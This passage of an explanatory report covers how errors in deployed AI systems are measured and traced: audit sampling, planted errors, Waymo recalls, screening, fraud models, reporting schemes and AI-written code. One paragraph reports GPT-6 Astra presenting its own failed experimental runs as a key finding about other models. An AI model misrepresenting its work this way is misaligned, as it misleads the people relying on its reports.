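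The customer can often check outputs that the developer can't inspect. The bookkeeping firm may have the contract, the summary and the June complaint, and it can compare them without sending any to the developer. If it checked 300 summaries and reported that 12 had the wrong notice period, the developer would have an error rate for that product without seeing any of the contracts.

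## Auditing a sample of outputs

The bookkeeping firm's check of 300 summaries would be a small audit if the firm picked the summaries without regard to complaints. The check found 12 errors, a rate of 4%, but with so few summaries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%.

### Deciding what counts as an error

The checkers need a written definition of an error before they start, because the definition can greatly change the result. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists rated AI answers to questions about the news. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%, but these figures include missing sources and lack of context. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy,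 including misquotation.

Which product looks worst depends on what counts as an error. Google's Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. But Gemini did best on factual accuracy, excluding misquotation, with significant issues in 14% of its answers compared with 16% to 20% for the others.

For contract summaries, the firm might count as an error any date, amount or obligation that differs from the contract. It also has to decide whether to count omissions, since leaving out the notice period adds no false statement but could harm the customer as much as misstating it.

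When no single document settles the answer, reviewers can first agree on which sources to use. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) checked AI advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. For each answer, two researchers agreed on authoritative sources, usually two to four, such as guidance from support organisations or a spyware maker's documentation.

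### Drawing the sample

The developer should have a computer pick the sample at random from a list of all the month's outputs, including the great majority that nobody rated. If privacy rules prevent the developer from reading some of the chosen outputs, it should count them as missing instead of replacing them with ones it can read. If it draws 1,520 outputs, can't read 300 of them and finds 15 errors in the rest, the error rate among the readable outputs is 1.2%. The rate for the whole sample could be as low as 1% if all the unreadable outputs are right, or as high as 21% if they are all wrong.

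A set of test questions can't replace this sample. NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with questions built from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The result is good evidence about how chatbots handle propaganda, but it doesn't give an error rate for the questions people usually ask.

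### How many outputs to check

The usual formula for the sample size is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the error rate the developer expects, m is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the developer needs a sample of 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,520 outputs.

| Expected error rate | Margin (percentage points) | Outputs to check |
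|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±2 | 860 |
| 10% | ±0.5 | 13,800 |
| 1% | ±0.5 | 1,520 |
| 1% | ±0.1 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 | 15,400 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so 1,520 is enough whether a product generates a million answers a month or a billion. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about six weeks. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many outputs.

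At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 1,520 would contain only about 15 errors. The formula's symmetrical margin is slightly off with so few errors. A Wilson interval suits rare events better, and here it runs from 0.6% to 1.6%. If the checkers find no errors, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.2%, but not that it is zero.

These margins cover only the luck of the draw. They assume that the checkers recognise every error they see.

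### What two reviewers both miss

Two people who check the same outputs independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Say reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. B has found 12 of A's 40 errors, or 30%. If B also catches 30% of all the errors, then B's 30 errors are 30% of the total, which must be about 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so both missed about 42. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some of them and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

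The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. It would have been 133 with 9 errors in common and 80 with 15.

The estimate is also likely to be too low, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to find. For example, a sample might contain 150 errors, 50 easy to find and 100 hard. Reviewer A catches 70% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 40 in total. Reviewer B catches 50% and 5%, or 30 in total. They have about 18 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 67 errors instead of 150. The formula would also leave out any kind of error that neither reviewer could spot, such as a breach of a law that neither knows.

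Reviewers who compare notes before finishing also increase the overlap and lower the estimate. Two AI reviewers may have the same effect without contact, since models often make the same mistakes. False alarms usually raise the estimate. If A flags ten correct answers that B passes, A's total rises but the overlap doesn't, so someone should confirm each finding before calculating the estimate.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

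An auditor can also directly measure how many errors reviewers miss. The auditor plants errors in some correct summaries, for example by changing "ninety days" to "thirty days", and mixes them in with the rest without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%. The 12 genuine errors they found then suggest that there were about 20, which raises the firm's estimated error rate from 4% to 6.7%.

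Good planted errors look natural and can be checked. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research manuscripts containing changed numbers, invalid statistics, exaggerated claims, and reversed conclusions or trends. For example, the abstract might give a larger speed-up than the results section, which a reviewer can catch only by comparing the two.

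In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers would flag 117 outputs, but only 22 of those would be real errors. Counting every flag as an error would give an error rate of 11.7%, more than double the true rate of 5%, while counting only confirmed errors would give 2.2%. Dividing the 22 confirmed errors by the 44% catch rate gives the correct total of 50.

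AI reviewers need the same test. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) had a model check a table of facts from research documents after the researchers had deliberately added mistakes to the table. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 swapped entries. It also cited page numbers in support of the swapped entries. Current models are much stronger, but a developer that relies on one for audits should still measure what it misses.

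The catch rate applies only to errors like the planted ones. Auditors plant the mistakes they can think of, and a hand-edited number may clash with the rest of the answer where a model's own error would not. The firm could reduce this problem by reusing real errors that were discovered late, such as the one in the manager's summary.

### Checking more of the high-stakes outputs

A simple random sample may contain few of the outputs that matter most. Suppose the bookkeeping chatbot writes 100,000 answers a month, including 5,000 contract summaries. A random sample of 1,000 answers would include about 50 summaries. If four of those were wrong, the true error rate for summaries could be from 3% to 19%.

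The firm could instead check 500 summaries and 500 other answers. Say it finds 40 errors in the summaries (8%) and 10 in the other answers (2%). The margin for summaries is now about 2.4 percentage points either way. But the raw total of 50 errors in 1,000 answers, or 5%, overstates the chatbot's error rate, because half the sample consists of summaries and only a twentieth of the traffic does. To correct this, the firm weights each group by its share of the traffic:

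0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.3%

The overall estimate becomes slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points instead of the 0.9 that a simple random sample of the same size would give. This small loss is worth accepting because the estimate for contracts is much better.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how far the raw error rate in a sample can differ from the true rate. The researchers ranked translations of Pali texts by risk and oversampled the riskiest. A panel of AI models found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 sampled passages, including 28% of the 500 riskiest and about 2.7% of the rest. The researchers therefore warn that the raw 6.9% is not the rate for the whole collection. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of how well AI detects money laundering, also labels its weighted figures to distinguish them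 from raw counts.

The translation study also shows why the firm can't check only the outputs that look risky. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of the collection would have caught an estimated 40% of the major errors, leaving 60% in passages ranked as safer.

### Audits of news answers and office work

The EBU study is one of the largest public audits of AI answers. It used 30 questions that came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

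If those answers were a simple random sample, the 45% with a significant issue would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because all the answers come from the same 30 questions. Excluding sourcing issues, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for a question about the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a noticeably different overall percentage.

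The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would make. Project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists flagged, but the published method doesn't describe a similar check of the answers the journalists passed. Planting errors in some answers would have helped show how often the journalists missed them. The assistants have changed since mid-2025, so the figures don't describe current products.

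Epoch AI, a research group, has audited much newer models on its own staff's work. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a November follow-up with newer models, none of the six models met the employee standard either (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

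In one of the October errors, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up might well have believed this finding.

Epoch's scores aren't error rates for deployed products, because Epoch chose the tasks itself rather than sampling customers' requests. It also dropped a chart-making task that one model could usually do acceptably on the first attempt. Dropping such a task makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but an audit that removed every task a model had mastered would never show the error rate falling.

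### Comparing experts with users

Prakash and colleagues collected both expert and user ratings of AI answers, which few audits do. They drew their questions from research literature and online forums and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The experts found 86% of 268 answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. In 21 cases, for example, the chatbots suggested a VPN as protection against threats such as spyware or online harassment. A VPN hides the user's network address, but it doesn't remove spyware from a phone.

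The researchers chose questions to cover every type of abuse, not to match how often people ask them, so the 86% isn't the rate in everyday use. When the two experts tested their agreement on 30 answers, they rated all 30 completely accurate, yet they later found inaccuracies in at least 44% of each chatbot's answers. Either those 30 answers were unusually accurate or the experts became stricter.

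The researchers then asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would feel following the advice. Depending on the chatbot, between 72% and just under 90% of ratings were "somewhat confident" or better. Participants were on average most confident in Aimee's advice, although the experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, more than for any other chatbot. Aimee's lead over Claude and GPT-4o was not statistically significant, but participants did not rate it lower for being less safe.

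Ruth had the lowest confidence ratings from users and the highest share of answers that experts judged inaccurate, at 62%. However, users may have been reacting to something other than the errors. Of 71 complaints that an answer was overwhelming, 41 were about Ruth, which opened every answer with a standard preamble.

Users were no more confident in the answers that experts considered perfect than in the others. This is weak evidence that users can't tell the difference, because the experts considered only 22 answers perfect. Users did notice some of the dangers. In 72 comments, they mentioned the fear that following the advice would provoke the abuser, which was also one of the experts' main concerns. In an experiment on AI refusals, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with genuine answers than with made-up ones in all five conditions. Satisfaction can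 therefore be some guide to accuracy on average, even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is accurate.

A developer could make the same comparison on its own product by checking whether users gave lower ratings to the answers its auditors found wrong. It would have to ask users to rate the sampled answers, because if they rated only 0.6% of answers unprompted, as the Google programmers did, a sample of 1,520 would include about nine ratings.

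## Deployments where the outcome becomes known

An audit depends on reviewers who can recognise an error. In some uses of AI, a later event settles the matter instead. A program crashes, say, or a cardholder disputes a payment. A developer can learn from such an outcome only if five conditions hold:

1. Someone can observe the outcome.
2. Someone can link it to a particular output.
3. It arrives while the records still exist.
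4. Someone can tell how far the AI caused it.
5. The developer sees it, as well as the customer.

The cleaning company's reply in June met the first condition. It also met the second if the manager still had the summary. A developer that deletes its logs after thirty days would not have met the third.

| Field | Outcome | Who has the record | Delay | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Failed test, revert, bug fix or incident | The company that owns the code | Minutes to years | Bugs that nobody finds |
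| Driving | Crash or traffic violation | Fleet operator, police, regulators, owners of nearby cameras | Seconds for a crash, weeks for a pattern | Violations that nobody records |
| Breast screening | Later cancer diagnosis | Hospitals and national registries | Months to about three years | Cancers that appear after follow-up ends |
| Card fraud | Dispute by the cardholder | Payment company | Days to about two months | Fraud that cardholders overlook, legitimate payments that the model blocks |
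| Advice and writing | Often none | The user, if anyone | Unknown | Most of them |

### Software after the merge

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which automated tests and colleagues check before anyone merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone can write a fix or revert it, which restores the old code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 programmers at one business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average programmer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

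Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, which is reassuring, but the measure is crude. It counts pull requests that undo earlier changes, without tracking whether anyone later reverted each AI-written change. Growth in the number of pull requests also lowers the share, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose programmers revert 2% of changes, always two months after merging them. If they merge 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in March, the 20 reverts in March are only 1% of that month's changes, even though the code is no better.

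The researchers also checked whether a change's author opened a bug fix in the same code repository soon afterwards. Within seven days, this happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after other changes. But authors also opened new-feature requests 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. The check would miss a fix by a colleague, and even its longer version covered only 14 days.

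The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per programmer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether programmers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had written.

Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the code, just as they do before complaining, so if fewer people know the code well, a flat revert rate is weaker evidence of quality than it used to be. The researchers conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. Their measures leave out production incidents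 and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

A bug can surface long after it is merged. The bookkeeping firm's notice-date function, for example, subtracts three calendar months instead of ninety days. Suppose the firm merges it in March. The function gives too late a date only for contracts that renew in May, and this year's deadlines for those contracts passed in February. Nobody can lose money from the bug until the following February, eleven months after the merge. It would pass the tests, a quick review and a 14-day check. If every customer happens to send notice a week early, nobody will find the bug or revert the code.

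The company that owns the code holds nearly all of this evidence, and even its own records may not show which code came from AI. Tool logs listed 113 of the programmers as never having used AI, but 36 of those 113 had submitted at least one pull request with the company's AI label. The logs also didn't record which model anyone had used. An AI developer that wanted to know whether its newest model caused more incidents would need the customer's repository history, incident reports and better logs.

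### Robotaxis and the crashes that didn't happen

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is in a much better position to find out about its software's errors. It develops the driving software, runs the service and owns the cars, whose sensors record what happens around them. US rules also require it to report crashes, including ones with only minor damage.

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Here the gaps are in the human record. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raised the human figure to account for this. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute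 for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes in its own comparison, which covered about 50 million driverless miles.

This is strong evidence about crashes, but a car can also drive dangerously without hitting anything. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then drove on. They did so because a software release had changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and they wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 vehicles had new software by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, so its crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

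Much of the later evidence came from outside Waymo. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing vehicles. In a letter published by NHTSA, the school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo was still installing it. But violations continued after the December recall, a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations had come after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

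Video of a violation doesn't show what caused it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January in which an automated car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus, as did five human drivers. An engineer who saw only the bus's video might have looked for the fault in the driving software. The car was empty, so there was no passenger to complain.

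Waymo had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in another 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, again without a collision. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy. With no cars on freeways, the incidents should stop whether or not the next fix works, so Waymo will have to get evidence about that fix from simulation, test drives or a cautious return.

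### Cancers found after a clear mammogram

When a screening programme misses a breast cancer, the patient usually learns of it months later. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screen and before the next appointment.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 of these in patients who had previously had breast surgery or still had biopsy clips. The median time from the clear screen to the diagnosis was 239 days. The AI tool had given eight of the 18 scans a low risk score. It had marked the site of the later cancer in only three.

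Doctors found half of the 18 cancers through extra MRI scans of high-risk patients. Without those scans, they would probably have found these cancers later. How soon an error becomes known therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people check for it.

In the UK, where women are routinely screened about every three years, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* allowed up to 39 months for a cancer to be found or another screening visit to take place. Local databases were missing some interval cancers, so the researchers used national records to work out how many there should be and added known cases. They also replaced women under 67 who had no follow-up with similar women who did. This was hard to avoid, but it leaves out women who moved away or stopped attending, whose results may have been different. A company that updates its model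 every year would have replaced the tested version at least twice before such a study ended.

A cancer found after a clear screen doesn't prove that the screen was wrong, because the tumour may not have been visible yet. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans from 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme and found visible signs in 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% of 46 interval cancers as false negatives and 41% as true negatives, while the rest had shown only minimal signs. Counting every interval cancer as a miss would greatly overstate the error rate. Radiologists who know that a patient developed cancer may also find signs that nobody could fairly have been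 expected to act on.

It will take even longer to learn whether AI screening saves lives. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that existing studies mostly report early measures, such as how many cancers the screening detects and how many women it calls back, and that none directly shows better survival.

### Blocked payments and selective labels

Card payments come close to meeting all five conditions. When a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder eventually sees the charge and disputes it, and the dispute identifies the exact payment. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's early account of the fraud system at the payment company Stripe, explains that a dispute may take a week, two weeks or two months to arrive. Stripe left out roughly the latest 60 days of payments when it trained a model, because fraud in that period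 could still look legitimate. Some fraud stays hidden even after that, such as a small charge that the cardholder never notices.

This works only for payments that go through. If the model blocks a payment, there is nothing to dispute, and Stripe can't observe whether the payment would have been fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes, or "labels", are available for a model to learn from. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge. If the judge denies a defendant bail, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other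 cases in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

Suppose a fraud model wrongly treats payments from one country as very risky. In one month it blocks all 1,000 of them, although only 50 are fraudulent. The other 950 blocks are mistakes, but none appears as an error in the company's data. The company might then train its next model only on payments it allowed, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution. That model would have no examples from the country to learn from, so the mistake can persist through repeated updates.

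The company can remedy this by letting some of the blocked payments through at random. If it allowed 5% of the 1,000, it would see 50 outcomes, of which two or three would probably be fraud. Each allowed payment represents 20 of the 1,000, so the company would estimate 40 to 60 frauds in total and realise that it was turning away good customers.

Manapat works through a larger example with made-up figures. A model scores a million payments and would normally block every one that scores above 50, but the company lets through a random 5% of those:

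| Score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Fraud observed | Estimated total fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The model identifies an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. About 20,000 of the 100,000 payments it would block are legitimate. Without the random sample, the company would know about the 10,000 frauds it had missed but not how many legitimate payments it was blocking.

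To get this information, the company knowingly lets 4,000 frauds through. Manapat recommends allowing more of the payments that score just over 50, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those that score near 100. The company then weights each allowed payment by one divided by its chance of being allowed, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. The estimates become less precise as the company lets fewer payments through.

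Ignoring the problem can also make the next model worse. Manapat recounts that a year after Stripe put its first model into use, it trained another in the same way. The new model did much worse in tests and also performed poorly in production. The first model had been blocking payments it scored as risky, so the new data no longer reflected the full range of fraud. Fraudsters had also changed their methods somewhat, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop.

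*How we built it* reports that Stripe's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if the system stopped every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

Random exceptions aren't always acceptable. For example, a hospital wouldn't send home one in twenty women with suspicious scans to see what happens. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes a partial remedy that uses existing disagreement between decision-makers. If one loan officer is stricter than another, some applicants whom the first would reject get a loan from the second, and their repayment records show whether the first would have been wrong to reject them. This gives no direct evidence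 about applicants whom every officer would reject. It may also fail if a bank replaces its officers with a single AI model, because that would remove the disagreement.

### Advice, research summaries and writing

People use general chatbots for many tasks that have no equivalent of a disputed payment. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers gave a model a set of papers they had chosen and asked it for a review. The review seemed competent at first but left out eleven of the papers, which the researchers could discover because they had the list. Someone who read only the review would have nothing to compare it with, and probably nothing would happen later to reveal the omission.

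Even a plain factual error may have no traceable consequence. If the manager's summary had given the notice period as 120 days instead of thirty, she would have sent her notice by 3 March, about a month before the real deadline. The cleaning company would have accepted it, and she would have gone on believing the wrong figure. The thirty-day error would also have gone undiscovered if she had decided to keep the cleaners. People discover errors mainly when someone acts on them and it goes badly, so a collection of discovered errors is useful for finding serious faults but can't give an error rate.

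Advice can also create its own selective labels. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she is too late for a refund. She doesn't apply, so the shop never gets the application it would have approved. If the chatbot wrongly tells another customer that she can have a refund, she will apply and be refused, and the shop may well learn of the mistake. If the shop corrects the chatbot using only the cases that reach its staff, it will mostly correct answers that were too generous.

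When a chatbot writes something for a user, the user may learn the outcome but be unable to tell whether the writing caused it. For example, a job applicant who sends a chatbot-written letter may get no reply because the letter was poor, another candidate was stronger, or the employer had already filled the job. The applicant can't test whether a different letter would have gotten a reply.

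## How errors found later reach the developer

Someone who discovers an AI error late usually finds its consequence, such as a refused cancellation or a security hole in a program. To correct the model, the developer has to trace this back to the product, the model version in use at the time, the prompt and the output. The routes by which errors reach the developer differ in who can use them and how much of this information they carry.

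| Route | From and to | What it usually identifies | What outsiders learn about a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or report inside the developer's own product | User to developer | The conversation, and through it the model version | Rarely anything |
| Support ticket | Customer to deployer, then perhaps to developer | Whatever the customer and deployer kept | Rarely anything |
| Flaw-report form | Mostly researchers, to a developer or security body | Often only the model's name | Sometimes a public notice |
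| Incident database | Journalists and the public, to everyone | The company or product | Whatever the press reports |
| Label on AI-written code | Programming tool, to anyone who reads the code | The tool and the exact code | That the code changed, not whether the model did |
| EU serious-incident report | System's provider to regulator | Product and software version, later the cause | Little, unless the regulator publishes it |
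| US medical-device report | Manufacturer or hospital to regulator | The device | Sometimes a recall notice |
| California incident report | Developer to state | Nature and date of the incident | A state summary from 2027 |
| Court decision | Judge to the public | The AI tool, in about one US lawyer case in five | The lawyer's penalty |

### From the user or the deployer

A report made inside the developer's own chatbot is the easiest to trace because it includes the conversation. A user can still file one months later if they can find the old conversation and think to go back to it. A colleague who received the answer by email has no feedback button to click.

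A deployer such as the bookkeeping firm can make its customers' complaints much more useful by keeping its own record of each prompt, output and model version. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs also return an identifier with every response, which the developer could use to look up the request if it still had the logs, but after thirty days it often no longer has them.

With the firm's record, the developer could instead run the same prompt again on the same version, if that version is still available. One attempt may prove little, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, while 50 runs have a 92% chance of producing it at least once. An engineer who closes the ticket after getting "ninety days" twice may therefore be dismissing a real fault.

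The deployer may also have no reason to involve the developer. It can add an instruction to its software ("quote the notice clause word for word") or switch to a competitor's model, and either may solve its customers' problem within a day. The developer would then see only fewer or slightly different requests, and the same fault would remain in every other product built on the model.

### Forms for reporting flaws

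Developers and security organisations also run formal reporting schemes, mainly for researchers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 of them and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Even experienced AI researchers often didn't know which schemes existed or which one to use.

Developers have said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed it. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through the API and inside other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor, and it has several versions and modes. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. A longer form makes a report easier to act on but probably discourages some people from sending one.

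An ordinary factual error, such as a wrong notice period, often falls outside what developers' reporting forms cover. In the survey, three of the four forms run by AI developers cover security vulnerabilities, and the fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, covers safety incidents. The schemes that accept reports about any system and any kind of incident are mostly public databases, whose operators can't change the model.

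Longpre and colleagues built an alternative, also called FLARE-AI, which accepts reports of any flaw, a scope taken from a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows follow-up questions only where they apply. The reporter can send the same report to several developers, databases and security bodies at once. This is useful because different models can have the same flaw, and there is little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face, among others, have helped to develop the system, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The people who tested early versions were security researchers reporting flaws they had already found. A user who doesn't know that an AI model caused a problem wouldn't look for such a form.

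### Public incident databases

The two best-known public databases of AI incidents both depend heavily on news coverage. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news service, while the AI Incident Database lists alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system is implicated. That database also accepts reports from the public. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so one incident can become several entries if some articles about it appear months or years afterward.

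Famous companies are also likely to have more entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents and found more linked to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how closely journalists watch it as much as how often it fails. According to the study, its databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world.

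Entries in public incident databases seldom help an engineer. The AI Incident Database lists the developer, deployer and implicated system separately, which most sources don't do, but one entity it lists as responsible is "large language model developers". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to work out why something happened. The databases are more useful for spotting broad trends.

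Suppose one faulty model gives 500 businesses the wrong notice period. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm spread over many deployments counts as one incident or many. In practice, this harm would probably not be counted at all, because no single business has lost enough for a newspaper to write about it.

### Labels on AI-written code

Programmers have much better records. Git, the system most of them use to store code, saves each change as a "commit" with an author, a date and a message. Some AI tools add a line to the message that lists the tool as co-author, or make the commit from their own account. If a line of code turns out to be faulty two years later, anyone with access to the code can find the commit that added the line and check whether it names an AI tool.

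A security lab at Georgia Tech uses these labels to trace published vulnerabilities to AI tools. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the method:

1. Software collects public security advisories and finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. Git's "blame" function shows which earlier commit wrote the lines that the fix changed.
3. The software searches that commit for traces of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
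4. A language model studies the fix to understand the vulnerability, then judges whether the AI-labelled commit caused it or merely touched the same file.

The latest count on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The monthly number rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The rise could be due to more AI-written code, better labelling or more people looking for vulnerabilities.

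The lab's count of AI-caused vulnerabilities is 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned, but AI's true share could be higher because the lab could not trace most of the advisories. It can trace a vulnerability only if the advisory comes with a fix, and only 24% did. Even then, it can recognise AI-written code only if the label is still there. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. AI tools appear to have written much of it, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because most of the traces were gone. From projects like this, he estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or 370 to 740. The estimate is rough, since OpenClaw may have kept unusually few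 traces.

Uneven labelling also makes it hard to compare tools. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, but the first labels 80% of its commits and the second labels 5%. The lab would find 80 cases from the first and five from the second, so the first would look 16 times as dangerous. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* quotes Zhao as saying that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most detections partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

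How much a search finds also depends on which records it covers. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that using only one detection method can undercount an agent's commits by a factor of up to about 30. The undercount is worst for agents like Claude Code, which mostly show up in commit messages rather than as separate accounts, so a search for bot accounts alone would miss nearly all of Claude Code's work.

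An error can also be wrongly attributed to an AI agent. Even in a project that uses an agent every day, a person may have written the line that failed. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of who fixes security flaws, therefore separates evidence that a project has adopted an agent from evidence that the agent wrote a given change.

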